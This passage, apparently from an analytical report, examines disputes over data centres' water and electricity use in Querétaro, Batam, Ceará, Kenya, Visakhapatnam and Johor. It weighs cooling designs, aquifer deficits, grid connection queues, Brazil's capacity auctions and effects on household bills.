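Today's data centres therefore cannot be the main cause of the valley's deficit, even on these assumptions. By 2030 they could account for a substantial part of the deficit if they used evaporative cooling, but only a negligible part if they used dry cooling.

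Buildings can also affect an aquifer by keeping rain from soaking into it. Teresa Roldán, an activist with Voceras de la Madre Tierra (Spokeswomen for Mother Earth), says that the data centres stand on land where rain used to refill the aquifer. Suppose a campus covers 50 hectares with roofs and asphalt, 550 millimetres of rain falls each year, and a tenth of it would have reached the aquifer. The loss would be 27,500 cubic metres a year, slightly more than the Microsoft affiliate is allowed to pump. A developer could avoid much of this loss by channelling the rain into infiltration basins.

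### The same water, seen from the town

In Viborillas, a town in Querétaro with several data centres around it, some residents said they get water three days a week, and others said they had gone a month without (Baptista and McDonnell, 2026, *Resistance blooms in Mexico's data centre valley*). "It feels like a party when we have water," said Brenda Almaraz, a mother who has joined the Antorchista movement, a national campaign group. The group is also asking the government about chicken farms, greenhouses, housing developments and car factories, so it is not blaming data centres alone.

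Marco Antonio del Prete, the state's secretary for sustainable development, said that blaming data centres was "simplifying" a problem that existed before they arrived. The aquifer figures support this, but an old shortage can get worse when a new customer joins the network. Comparing the hours of supply in Viborillas before and after each data centre opened would be a fairer test, although housing, factories and drought also changed over the same years.

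The most widely repeated estimate of data centre water use in Colón is probably too high. Nearshore Americas' *Water-Guzzling Data Centers Spark Outrage Across Latin America* reports that three planned data centres could use up to 4 million litres a day. That figure may come from tripling the 1.36 million litres a day it gives for a single 15 MW site. But removing all the heat from 15 MW by evaporation takes only about 540,000 litres a day. Adding the water that operators drain from cooling towers raises the intake to roughly 720,000 litres, about half the reported figure for one site.

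Even so, the estimate looks small or large depending on the comparison. Four million litres a day is 1.46 million cubic metres a year, or 2.6% of the aquifer's deficit. Divided among Colón's roughly 65,000 residents, it is about 61 litres each per day, a large part of what a household with rationed water receives. Residents would notice at once if the data centres took that much from the town's network, but if it came from a separate well, the effect on the taps might be small or take years to appear.

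Public supply also depends on how many wells and pipes the utility has. The state water commission (CEA) is spending 80 million pesos on new wells in four municipalities, including Colón, according to GlobalMedia's *CEA invertirá 80 mdp en generación de pozos de agua* (2026). New wells can shorten a town's water cuts, but they can also draw the aquifer down further.

### A hotel with 300 rooms

Del Prete told the state congress on 23 September 2026 that a medium-sized data centre of 25 MW uses as much water as a 300-room hotel, a 100-bed hospital or a building with 1,000 workers. He also said that the sites use treated water rather than drinking water.

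At 400 litres per room per day, the hotel in Del Prete's comparison would use about 44,000 cubic metres a year. A data centre running 25 MW of computing all year on that much water would have a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a site of that size uses about 265,000 cubic metres a year at the median, 81,000 if it sprays water only above 20 °C, and under 6,000 if it sprays only above 30 °C. Del Prete's figure is therefore plausible for a data centre that mostly cools without evaporating water, but too low by a factor of about six for one that evaporates water nearly all year.

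Many data centres in Querétaro may well use dry cooling. Amazon promised air cooling in Colón, and Adriana Rivera, who heads MexDC, says most data centres in Mexico have efficient systems that leave the industry "shielded by technology". But El Economista's *Ante cuestionamientos por consumo de recursos, buscan medir impacto* (2026) reports that Del Prete also told the deputies that the state had no obligation to measure the sites' water use and was only starting to do so.

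A data centre also returns much less water than a hotel that takes in the same amount. At the American rates Han and colleagues found, the hotel would use up around 5,000 cubic metres a year and send the rest to the sewers, where a utility could treat it for reuse, while the data centre would use up about 33,000.

The claim about treated water does not fit every site either. The Microsoft affiliate has a title to pump groundwater, although it may pump less than the title allows.

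### What Querétaro plans to measure

Mexican rules class data centres as service companies, so they have not had to report their water use as manufacturers do. Baptista and McDonnell reported in February 2026 that the state had not answered requests for the figures from Roldán's group. They also found that the state exempted data centres inside industrial parks from the environmental impact reports that usually show how much water a project needs.

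The state now plans to collect the figures in two steps, according to *Centros de datos en Querétaro deberán presentar su consumo de agua* (Mascott, 2026). A developer will first state the site's water use in its preventive report, a short environmental filing that can replace a full impact study. The operator will then report its use in an annual operating record, which also covers emissions and waste. Del Prete's ministry agreed on the annual record with MexDC, and he said on 14 October that the first public figures would be available in 2027.

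A separate pilot with the state water commission is meant to measure how much first-use water, rather than treated wastewater, the sites take. Patricia Hernández Martínez, director of the national association of water utilities, described the pilot in *Tecnológicas deben transparentar uso de agua en centros de datos en México* (Riquelme, 2026). She complained that companies request the water they need today without disclosing their expansion plans for the next ten years. A utility may then approve a supply it can manage now and run short when the sites expand.

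An annual total would show whether the hotel comparison is right, but not the peaks in water use on hot days. The pilot could show how much of the water use competes with household use.

On 6 October 2026, environmental groups called for the state to stop approving new data centres as a precaution until somebody has worked out how many the area can support and assessed their cumulative effects. They pointed to the condition of four aquifers around the state capital (Mascott, *Ambientalistas piden frenar nuevos centros de datos en Querétaro*, 2026). In September, Oxfam México had issued a warning about Colón and neighbouring El Marqués, and had called for rules specific to data centres and rigorous environmental assessments (Sociedad Noticias, *Oxfam alerta por agua, energía y tierras en Querétaro*, 2026).

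A suspension would do little for the aquifer this year, because the existing sites account for so little of the deficit. The argument for one is that it makes sense to learn how much water they take before approving several times as many. However, the state could protect the aquifer without stopping construction by approving only designs that cool without evaporation and limiting water use in each permit.

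The activists and the ministry are barely talking. In early November Voceras de la Madre Tierra turned down Del Prete's invitation to discuss the figures, saying it was not up to them to go to him (Mascott, 2026, *Ambientalistas descartan reunión con Del Prete por centros de datos en Querétaro*). Del Prete has since promised that the data centres will be open about the environmental information activists have requested, and said his ministry would never authorise a project with a significant impact (GlobalMedia, *Sedesu garantizará transparencia de los centros de datos*). Without measurements, it is hard to see how the ministry could judge a project's impact.

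Mexico also reformed its national water law in December 2025, largely ending direct transfers of water rights between private holders. Conagua now decides who receives those rights, so it can ask what a data centre would do with a farmer's old allowance before granting it. Óscar Jovanny Zavala Gamboa, a senior lawyer at Conagua, said in October 2026 that the commission was preparing rules on metering and reuse, and that the president's legal office was reviewing the draft regulation for the reformed law.

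The industry prefers a voluntary scheme. Rivera said in November that MexDC was discussing how its members could offset the water they use and bring the sector's footprint to zero. Offsetting usually means paying to save or restore an equal volume somewhere else. It would help Colón only if that water were saved or restored in the same aquifer or on the same network.

### Dry taps in Batam

Singapore's demand for computing has helped bring data centres to Batam, an Indonesian island across the strait. The island has no large rivers and depends mainly on rain-fed reservoirs. *Sin agua para cocinar o bañarse* (2026), an AFP report published by Aristegui Noticias, describes a water shortage that residents say has lasted a year and worsened over the six months to November 2026.

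Juniardi Adinda Sembiring Gurukinayan, a trader, told AFP that people on the island at first thanked God for the arrival of industry. Then the municipal water supply began to fail, and he sometimes could not shower or cook rice. In the coastal settlement of Mata Ikan, residents used seawater to wash after going to the toilet. Sulastri said that neighbours with small food stalls could no longer make ice cubes, and that the water the government delivered by tanker was smelly and yellowish.

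At the worst point of the shortage, dozens of residents protested outside Nongsa Digital Park, a new complex of data centres and other facilities in a special economic zone. They believed its construction was connected to the shortage. BW Digital, DayOne and Princeton Digital Group are among the companies that run or plan data centres there.

The water company, Air Batam Hilir, blamed a long drought made worse by a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific Ocean that usually reduces rainfall in Indonesia. Its spokesperson, Ginda Alamsyah, said the nearby Nongsa reservoir had fallen sharply and a power failure had made the interruptions worse. An industry source told AFP that the park gets its water from a different reservoir, Duriangkang.

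If that is true, and the homes around the park depend on the Nongsa reservoir, the data centres did not empty it. But the source is anonymous and comes from the industry being blamed. The argument also depends on the two supplies being separate. If Air Batam Hilir can send treated water from one part of the island to another, the water it sells to the park could have gone to Mata Ikan. A map of the pipes and a record of which valves were open would show whether the supplies were separate.

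The residents give strong evidence of a shortage but only weak evidence of its cause. The shortage overlapped with both a drought and the growth of the park, so its timing fits either explanation. Construction can also disrupt supply independently of cooling, for instance if excavators break a water main, though AFP reports no such accident.

In Batam the temperature rarely falls below 20 °C, so a cooling system that sprays water whenever the air is warmer than that would run day and night. A 100 MW site can lose 3.6 million litres a day this way, enough to supply 24,000 people at 150 litres each. Gaw Capital Partners, another owner at the park, told AFP that its sites should use closed-loop systems, which need less fresh water, but that term doesn't specify how the heat is released outdoors.

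In late September 2026 the authorities told data centre developers to build seawater desalination plants for their cooling systems, to avoid putting more pressure on local supplies. The order suggests that officials expect cooling to use enough water to affect the island's supply, though it is not an admission that the park caused the shortage.

Desalinating seawater would add little to a data centre's electricity use. It takes roughly 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so a 100 MW site using a million cubic metres a year would need about 0.4% more power. The plants cost money and take time to build, and the very salty water they return to the sea could harm nearby marine life if developers place the outlet badly. Until the plants are running, any site that evaporates water must get it from somewhere else.

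### The records that would settle it

Suppose a town and its data centre together need 10 million litres of water on a hot day, and the waterworks can deliver 9 million. The data centre uses 500,000 litres, or 5% of demand. Without it, the shortfall would be half as large. Both figures are correct, but company statements tend to use the 5%, while protesters care about the effect on the shortfall.

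If the waterworks could deliver 9.5 million litres, there would have been no shortage without the data centre. But the same is true of any other customer that uses 500,000 litres, such as a poultry farm or a new housing estate. Treating the data centre as the cause therefore depends on a judgement that the newest or least essential customer should have its supply cut first. That judgement is political, although measurements can show how much water a cut to the data centre would free.

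To do this calculation for a real shortage, an investigator needs the data centre's metered water use by site, source and day. Site figures are needed because a company average that includes dry-cooled buildings can understate the use of an evaporatively cooled one. The source shows whether the data centre and the households share a well, a reservoir or a treatment plant. Daily readings show how much water the site used on the days when household taps were dry.

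The water utility would have to publish matching records of its deliveries to each district, the level of each reservoir and the hours when pumps were out of service. In Batam, these would show whether the taps failed because the reservoir was low, the power was off or the water went elsewhere. For an aquifer, several years of records of water levels in nearby wells and of the amounts pumped by farms, towns and factories matter more than daily readings.

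Under its water title, the Microsoft affiliate in Colón must meter its well and send Conagua the readings every day. Conagua could publish these readings now to show how much of the 25,000 cubic metres the company pumps.

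## Who gets the electricity?

Some of Mexico's new data centres are finished but have no electricity. The industry association MexDC said on 26 November 2026 that others were running on less power than planned, according to El Economista's *Centros de datos ya construidos en México esperan conexión eléctrica* (2026). Saving water can worsen the shortage, because a site that stops cooling by evaporation to protect an aquifer may need more electricity for chillers.

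Electricity can be scarce for reasons other than a lack of power stations. President Claudia Sheinbaum said in February 2025 that Querétaro mainly needed more transmission capacity, according to El Economista's *La energía añade tres años al desarrollo de un centro de datos* (2026). Brazil's grid operator turned away large customers in Ceará, a state known for its wind farms.

### Why a network runs out of room

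Electricity travels over high-voltage lines to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for towns and factories. Lines and transformers overheat if they carry too much power, and the voltage drops at the far end of a long, heavily loaded line.

Suppose two lines feed a city and each can carry 400 MW. Operators plan for the failure of any one line, so the city can safely draw only 400 MW. Its demand averages 220 MW and climbs to 340 MW on the hottest evenings, which leaves room for only 60 MW more. A 100 MW data centre would fit on almost every day of the year, but the network company would still have to refuse it or add capacity.

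Ordinary customers reach their highest demand at different times, so a network operator can promise them more power in total than it could deliver at once. A data centre runs near its maximum day and night, so planners have to count nearly all of its demand towards the peak. A developer could offer to drop to 60 MW on the evenings when the grid is most strained, which is easier for a site that trains models than for one that answers users.

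Mughees and colleagues add another limit, the local network's ability to hold its voltage after a fault. Data centres switch to backup supply when the voltage dips, to protect their computers. In July 2026 a fault on one line in the Northern Virginia area made more than 3,000 MW of data centre load drop off the grid, the largest such event on record. Regional voltage rose until operators restored normal conditions. On a small national grid, a far smaller loss of load could do as much harm.

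### Finished sites in Mexico

MexDC expects Mexico's operating data centre capacity to rise from 279 MW in April 2026 to 484 MW in January 2027. The forecast includes all 205 MW under construction in April, so it assumes the new sites will have power by then. The association has not said how many finished sites are waiting for power, or how large they are.

Juan Carlos Mondragón, president of MexDC and head of the operator Odata's expansion in Mexico, said that a line of two or three kilometres took him four years to complete instead of the planned six months. He also said that bringing a 100 MW project up to full power can take a year of tests.

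Several projects in Querétaro depend on El Blanco, a substation that the American developer CloudHQ is building in Colón. In March 2026 the state government said it was 92% complete and expected it to open in June. In October the state's development secretary, del Prete, expected power around the turn of the year. The director of the state energy agency has given an estimate of the second half of 2027.

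Luis Lugo, CloudHQ's head in Mexico, said that land had added two years to the schedule for the company's campus and electricity had added three. When the federal government presented the project in September 2025, CloudHQ had secured power for 200 MW of the planned 900 MW.

MexDC has a reason to stress the delays because it wants the government to build faster, but the government's own electricity plan for 2025 to 2039 reports low voltage on the corridor that supplies Querétaro and warns that these lines have run close to their limit. In October 2025 the state utility, the Comisión Federal de Electricidad (CFE), was still deciding on a project to add 675 megavolt-amperes of transformers, enough for somewhat under 675 MW. The plan calls for the project to be ready by April 2028.

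Ivette Castillo, an executive at the equipment maker GE Vernova, estimates that Mexico's grid operator has requests for about 7,000 MW (Gante, 2026, *Data centers concentran casi un tercio de las solicitudes*). Data centres account for 1,500 to 2,000 MW of that, and industrial parks and other large consumers for the rest. *México tiene en espera inversiones en centros de datos* (Gestión, 2026) reports that at least ten companies are waiting for more capacity before they develop new projects.

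A queue for electricity can exaggerate demand. According to a newspaper column, *El límite ya no es el agua* (Reséndiz Jaime, 2026), the 18 data centres operating in Querétaro asked for 540 MW, while about 200 MW was operating in the state. The gap may be future growth, but when applications are handled in date order, a developer also gains by applying early and asking for a lot. The capacity it reserves is then unavailable to a factory that applies later.

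### How large is the load at Pecém?

The TikTok data centre in Ceará would be a large electricity customer. In *A grande caixa preta da campanha eleitoral do Ceará*, a column for the newspaper O POVO, Linhares (2026) puts the Pecém complex at 200 to 300 MW at first, with a planned expansion to as much as 1,000 MW. He compares this with about 1,500 MW for the whole state, a figure he attributes to the governor.

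Official and industry documents broadly support the column. A presentation published by CCEE, Brazil's electricity trading chamber, lists an initial authorisation of 300 MW and a possible total of 900 MW after a second phase. *PORTARIA SNTEP/MME Nº 2.815, DE 7 DE AGOSTO DE 2024* (Ministério de Minas e Energia, 2024), which approves the connection route, gives no figure in megawatts but describes a single 230 kV line, 6.8 kilometres long, to an existing substation. Given the size of its conductors, the line could carry very roughly 500 to 600 MW, which is more than enough for the first phase but too little for 1,000 MW.

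| Load at Pecém, running all year | Electricity per year | Share of Ceará's current 1,500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 1.8 TWh | 13% |
| 300 MW | 2.6 TWh | 20% |
| 900 MW | 7.9 TWh | 60% |
| 1,000 MW | 8.8 TWh | 67% |

*Novos data centers no Ceará consumirão mais energia que todo o estado* (Giannotti, 2026) reports that the projects in Caucaia would use as much electricity as 4.5 million homes, more than all the homes in Ceará. The headline claims they will use more than the whole state, which also has factories, shops and farms. At around 170 kWh a month per home, 4.5 million homes use as much as a 1,000 MW site running all year, so the estimate describes the complex at its full planned size, not the two buildings due to open first.

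### Brazil replaces its queue with an auction

In April 2025 it looked as if much of the planned demand at Pecém would never be connected to the grid. Casa dos Ventos, the company that started the data centre project, had asked for 2,000 MW there for the data centre and a hydrogen plant, and the Australian company Fortescue had asked for just over 1,000 MW for hydrogen. ONS, the national grid operator, refused most of this capacity, citing grid stability. *Projetos de R$ 128 bi em hidrogênio verde e data center* (Dyniewicz, 2025) reports that Casa dos Ventos got clearance at one substation but not at the other.

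The companies felt misled because, according to a Casa dos Ventos director, the federal planning company EPE had announced about 2,000 MW of spare capacity at Pecém in 2024, and three consultancies had confirmed it. The head of the hydrogen industry's association accused ONS of being too cautious since a blackout in 2023, and ONS replied that its safety requirements had not changed. Nivalde de Castro, who coordinates a research group on electricity at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, pointed out that the companies had not made their final investment decisions, and that if they withdrew after Brazil built the lines, the sector would be left with lines it did not need. The industry feared that a new line would not be ready before 2032.

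The grid authorities cleared the first 300 MW of the data centre (Developing Telecoms, *Will wind energy power new data centre development in northeastern Brazil?*). The federal government then replaced the grid connection queue for other applicants with "access seasons", periods in which ONS collects all requests and studies them together (Ministério de Minas e Energia, *DECRETO Nº 12.772, DE 5 DE DEZEMBRO DE 2025*, 2025). The decree gave ONS ten months to hold the first season and requires at least two a year from the following year.

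Under the Ministério de Minas e Energia's *PORTARIA NORMATIVA MME Nº 129, DE 24 DE ABRIL DE 2026* (2026), every applicant gets a place if a connection point has enough capacity. If it doesn't, applicants bid, and the capacity goes mainly to whoever offers the highest premium per kilowatt. Winners pay the premium in full before they receive their access papers, and ONS must use the money to reduce all users' transmission charges. When new consumers and new power stations compete for the same capacity, consumers normally come first.

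The winner must also sign a contract and deposit a guarantee worth 40 months of transmission charges, according to Mayer Brown's *Brazil Publishes Guidelines for the Access Seasons* (2026). Charges start on the date in the contract, even if the new line is late and the customer can't use it. Under this rule, the developer would have paid for Mondragón's four-year wait. A winning bidder that fails to pay loses the capacity and its bid bond, and cannot enter the next two seasons.

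This discourages speculative requests, but it favours whoever has the most money. A technology company can outbid a food processor for the same substation, regardless of which employs more people or needs that location. Households do not have to bid against either company, because the decree does not cover the distribution companies that supply them.

The decree requires ONS to decide requests from projects already in the old queue before the first season, and to subtract the capacity they receive from the amount on offer. Casa dos Ventos worried that this was not enough for its second phase, Pecém II, and asked the regulator Aneel to protect its capacity up to 2030, according to New Energy Events' *Casa dos Ventos seeks regulatory action to secure 2030 transmission access*. In a June letter, ONS (2026) records interim orders that kept the priority and reserved capacity of several data centres,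 including two of Odata's, while the rules changed.

The 2025 shortage has eased for some. ONS released 7,000 MW for data centres across Brazil in April 2026 (BNamericas' *Race for energy*, 2026). In June the French renewable energy company Voltalia announced a contract for 322 MW at Pecém, which it plans to use for data centres (Petronotícias' *VOLTALIA GARANTIU CONEXÃO DE MAIS DE 300 MW PARA ATENDER DATA CENTERS*).

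### Does the cost reach household bills?

A new power line can raise or lower other customers' bills. If a network costs $150 million a year and serves an average demand of 1,500 MW, about the same as Ceará's, its customers would have to pay $100,000 a year for each megawatt of average demand. A home that uses 2,000 kWh a year would pay $22.83 a year towards the network.

A developer asks for 300 MW. The network company spends $200 million on a line and a substation, and repayments and upkeep add $20 million a year to its costs. All customers pay the same rate per megawatt.

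| What happens next | Cost per MW per year | The home's yearly network charge |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre never opens | $113,333 | $25.88 |
| It opens and pays for 100 MW | $106,250 | $24.26 |
| It pays for 200 MW | $100,000 | $22.83 |
| It pays for 300 MW | $94,444 | $21.56 |
| It pays for 300 MW and for the new line itself | $83,333 | $19.03 |

The household gains if the data centre pays for more than 200 MW, because the data centre then also helps to pay for the existing network. The household loses if the developer reserves 300 MW, uses only a third of it and pays only for what it uses. In this example, a Brazilian-style guarantee of 40 months' charges on 300 MW would be about $94 million, a little under half the cost of the line.

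Network charges are only one part of a bill. If the extra demand forces the operator to run more expensive power stations and the price of electricity rises by $1 per megawatt-hour, the home pays another $2 a year, more than the $1.27 it saved on network charges in the fourth row. Where governments subsidise household electricity, as Mexico's does, the extra cost may fall on taxpayers first.

CloudHQ's substation at El Blanco resembles the case in the last row. CloudHQ is building it, and del Prete said in June that it would then pass to CFE and serve other users as well. Under that arrangement, Querétaro gets equipment it needs, but the timing depends on the developer's schedule.

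### Generators on the site

A developer whose data centre is finished but has no grid connection can generate its own power. *El cuello de botella de la IA* (Gante 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Mexican industry was considering hybrid schemes because of limits on both the grid and self-supply. Developers usually choose gas turbines or engines to run day and night, and keep diesel generators mostly for emergencies.

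Diesel generators and gas turbines both emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone. A large emergency diesel generator without a catalyst emits around 6 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 600 kilograms an hour at a 100 MW site. A gas turbine without a catalyst emits about 0.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 40 kilograms an hour at the same site. If the turbines run all year, they emit about 350 tonnes, as much as the diesel generators would emit in 580 hours. A catalyst can remove roughly nine-tenths of the turbines' emissions.

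Diesel generators cause short, severe episodes of air pollution near a data centre, like the one Google's Uruguayan study predicted for a power cut, while gas plants add a smaller amount of pollution every day. How much people breathe depends on the height of the chimneys, the wind and the distance to the nearest homes. Chile's review threshold is based on how much diesel a site stores, which is a poor guide to either kind of pollution. Running 100 MW on gas turbines all year would also release nearly half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost twenty times the Uruguayan ministry's estimate for Google's site.

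A temporary gas plant may run for longer than its owner intended, because every delay at a substation like El Blanco prolongs its use, and a company that has already paid for turbines has less reason to press for the power line.

### Do data centres pay for new wind farms?

Data centre developers argue that their projects add clean power. Banks lend more readily to a wind farm if a company with good credit has agreed to buy its output for many years, and few have better credit than the large technology companies.

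Ceará needs such buyers. Aneel issued 36 new wind permits in the state in 2022 and six in 2025, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Data centers impulsionam nova onda da energia eólica no Ceará* (2026). Elbia Gannoum, who heads the Brazilian wind industry's association, blames the fall on a lack of new contracts since 2023, and says deals with data centres began in 2025 and have continued. In May 2026 Omnia, which is building the TikTok site, signed a US$2 billion agreement with Casa dos Ventos and became a partner in some of its generating assets. The power will come from wind farms in Ceará and Piauí.

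This is good evidence that companies are investing in wind power, but weaker evidence that they are adding to it, since a company can also buy into turbines that already run or that someone else would have built. Gannoum represents the turbine industry, and permits had not recovered by 2025. She says a wind farm takes two years from contract to completion, so the deals of 2025 and 2026 should lead to more permits and construction by 2027 or 2028. If they don't, the contracts have mostly changed who owns the existing power.

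Turbines in north-eastern Brazil produce perhaps 45% of their maximum output over a year, so matching a data centre's steady 200 MW demand takes about 445 MW of wind capacity. The data centre still draws on the rest of the grid in calm hours, and the turbines produce a surplus in windy ones. A contract that matches demand only over the year therefore does little for the evening peak unless somebody also pays for batteries.

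A site near the wind farms does have an advantage. ONS sometimes orders wind farms in the north-east to cut their output because the lines cannot carry it all, and a large local customer can use some of the surplus without a new line to the south. Diário do Nordeste puts the investment that these cuts have stalled in Ceará at R$11 billion.

The way Omnia buys its power also affects other customers' bills. Brazilian companies that count as "self-producers" of electricity, including those that own a share of a wind farm, avoid some of the surcharges that fund subsidies in the electricity sector. The remaining customers have to cover the difference.

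### A geothermal data centre in Kenya

Nearly every home in Brazil and Mexico has electricity, but about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none, including roughly a quarter of Kenya's population. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, announced one of Africa's most ambitious AI plans, a data centre at Olkaria in Kenya's Rift Valley that would run on geothermal power. It was to start at 100 MW and could grow to 1,000 MW.

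A 100 MW site uses enough electricity in a year to supply 2.4 million homes at 30 kWh a month, which covers lights, phones, a television and little else. Cancelling the data centre would not bring power to homes without electricity, because most of them lack a line and the money for a connection, and spare power at Olkaria does not reach them.

Geothermal plants suit steady demand because steam comes out of the ground at the same rate all day. Kenyan demand drops so far at night that operators have had to release steam unused. A data centre could buy the power this steam would generate, and its payments could help finance new wells.

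Kenya's electricity demand peaks in the evening at about 2,400 MW, when the grid operator relies on imports and costly oil-fired plants. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW would add about 4% to that peak, which new geothermal wells could cover if they opened first. The full 1,000 MW would add more than 40%. If the data centre opened before the wells, the operator would have to burn more oil or cut off some customers, and a data centre's contract normally guarantees its supply in a way that a household's does not.

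Kenya's regulator could allow the site each megawatt only once a matching megawatt of new geothermal capacity is running, and could reserve the right to cut the site's supply during the evening peak. It could also put part of the site's network charges towards connecting homes. Without terms like these, the country could sell its cheapest and steadiest power to a foreign customer and leave households paying for oil-fired power.

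## How have disputes gone in India, Malaysia and South Africa?

Objectors in India, Malaysia and South Africa, like residents of Querétaro and Batam, complain that households already short of water or electricity will have to share it with data centres. The three disputes have gone differently. In Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, Google is clearing land while its opponents go to court. The Malaysian state of Johor has granted its data centres less than a third of the treated water they requested. In Cape Town, an appeal has suspended a planning decision that the city's tribunal made without any figures for water or power.

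### Google at Visakhapatnam

Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on an AI campus at Visakhapatnam, a port in the state of Andhra Pradesh where submarine cables from Singapore come ashore. The campus would have an initial capacity of about 1,000 MW and be the company's largest data centre outside the United States. The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026) gives an opening date of 2028.

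Excavators were clearing forest and farmland for the 600-acre (243-hectare) site in October 2026, according to New Vision's *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026), an AFP news agency report. One campaign poster showed handcuffs around Google's logo, and another warned that people "cannot drink data". Two months earlier, AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026) described a hillside above the site stripped to red earth and cut into terraces.

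The objections to Google's $15 billion data centre project in Andhra Pradesh concern water, land and wildlife. The site is next to the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, and the project faces court challenges over the sanctuary and the project's water use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google's $15bn India data centre is running into water and wildlife*). The dispute has reached the Andhra Pradesh High Court. Google and the state government say that the project complies with the regulations and includes measures to protect water (Pandey, 2026, *Google's $15 Billion Andhra Pradesh Data Centre Project Faces Water, Wildlife Concerns*).

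Whether those measures are enough depends mostly on the cooling. Based on the simulation by Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 1,000 MW of computing running all year would evaporate between 3.3 million and 23 million cubic metres of water on site, with a median of about 10.6 million. On a day when the whole site relied on evaporation, it would lose about 36 million litres, enough for 240,000 people at 150 litres each. That would be a large new demand on the supply of Visakhapatnam, which has around two million inhabitants. But if Google's chips accept coolant at 45 °C, dry coolers could cool them until the air reached 40 °C, which is rare on that coast, and the campus would evaporate almost no water. Residents would learn more from a binding limit on water use than from a general promise to protect water.

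### India's test is floor space

India's main rule on environmental clearance is the Environment Impact Assessment Notification of 2006. It lists the kinds of project that need clearance before work starts, and data centres have no entry of their own. Developers therefore apply under the entries for buildings, which sort projects by size:

| Built-up area or site | What the developer submits | Public hearing |
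|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 m² | Nothing under this entry | None |
| 20,000 to 150,000 m² | An application form and a concept plan | None |
| 150,000 m² or more, or a site of at least 50 hectares | A full impact study | None |

Google's campus covers 243 hectares, nearly five times the threshold for the largest class, so it should need a full study. But the notification exempts building projects of any size from public consultation. A mine or chemical plant with effects on this scale would normally face a public hearing.

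The State Environment Impact Assessment Authority decides on the clearance. The central government appoints its members from the state's nominees, and in this case the state government is one of the project's main supporters. Clearing land that is legally forest also needs the central government's approval, and building close to a sanctuary can require approval from a national wildlife board. Opponents can appeal against a clearance to the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court, normally within 30 days.

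Floor space is a slightly better threshold than the tonnes of diesel that Chile uses. The TikTok buildings at Pecém and the site planned in Cape Town both have roughly 1.4 MW per 1,000 square metres. At that density, India's lower threshold applies to data centres above about 28 MW, and a full study becomes compulsory at about 210 MW, or at a lower load if the plot is large. But the racks that hold AI chips now draw ten times as much power as those of 2020. As developers fit more megawatts into each square metre, larger loads will fall below the full-study threshold and need only a form and a plan.

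The central government tried to narrow the rule in January 2025 by exempting industrial sheds, schools and colleges from the building entry. A data centre developer might have claimed that exemption, but the Supreme Court struck it down that August.

### Did India's data centres use 150 billion litres?

Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) estimate that 271 data centres in India used about 150 billion litres of water in 2024 and expect the total to double by 2030, but they cite no source for the 2024 figure. Their paper, *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, models the effects of government-backed AI computing in the Global South.

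The figure of 150 billion litres does not fit the rest of the paper, in which a 1 MW data centre can use 25.5 million litres a year. At that rate, 150 billion litres would cool about 5,900 MW, while industry estimates put India's total capacity at the end of 2024 at roughly 1,000 to 1,400 MW. The paper's model of a cluster of AI chips in India uses a lower rate, about 17.5 million litres per MW, which would require about 8,600 MW. The average per site also looks too high, at about 550 million litres for each of the 271 sites. Google's whole campus in Chile used 397 million in 2023, and many Indian data centres are small.

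The estimate of 150 billion litres is probably at least four times too high for the water the data centres themselves used. Even 1,400 MW running at full power all year, with every site using 25.5 million litres per megawatt, would use only about 36 billion litres. The water that power stations evaporate would add about 90 billion, assuming a PUE of 1.5 and just under 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the top of the range in Masanet's review. That still falls short of 150 billion. The total could reach that figure if it included water that power stations withdraw and return to rivers, but it would then be a poor measure of competition with farms and households.

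A national total cannot show whether Visakhapatnam has water to spare, so it does not weaken the case against any particular site. Indian campaigners would do better to ask for Google's peak daily water use there.

### Johor cuts the requests for water

Johor, the Malaysian state opposite Singapore, drew $35 billion in data centre investment after Singapore temporarily stopped approving new sites, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). Protests in 2026 against a data centre complex at the state's southern tip were the first of their kind in Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

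In November 2025 officials in Johor had already said they would no longer approve Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres, because these used too much water. Tiers are an industry scale for reliability, however, and do not show how a building releases its heat. A Tier 1 site has a single route for power and cooling and stops when either fails, while engineers can repair any part of a Tier 3 site without switching off the servers. A Tier 4 site with cooling towers can evaporate far more water than a Tier 1 site with dry coolers. Companies that sell computing to large customers seldom build below Tier 3, so the ban probably stopped few of the projects that worried residents.

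Johor has had more effect through the amount of water it grants. On 20 November 2026 Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, a member of the state's executive council, told lawmakers that data centre developers had asked for 73.088 million litres of treated water a day. The state had approved 21.277 million litres, or 29%, for the 19 centres now operating (EconoTimes, *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output*, 2026). A week later the chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said that every application must pass a technical evaluation before it receives planning permission (Free Malaysia Today, *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres*, 2026).

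The gap between the request and the approval may mean that officials refused water the developers needed, forcing them to change their designs. Or the developers may have asked for more than they needed, as companies do when they apply for electricity, and officials cut the excess. The Star's *Johor data centres turn to recycled water* (2026) supports the first explanation in part, since treated wastewater would replace some of what the state refused.

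The approved volume does limit how the sites can be cooled. Johor is as warm as Batam, where a cooling system that sprays water above 20 °C runs day and night. If three-quarters of the 21.277 million litres a day evaporates, it can remove the heat from about 440 MW. Any larger load has to use recycled water or dry cooling. A limit in litres therefore constrains the design directly, unlike a ban on tiers.

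### What 1.05% leaves out

Johor officials blamed drought and El Niño, not data centres, for the fall in the state's reservoirs, according to Berita Harian, a Malay-language newspaper in Singapore. Its article *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) puts the 21.277 million litres at 1.05% of the state's average output of treated water, which implies an output of about 2,030 million litres a day.

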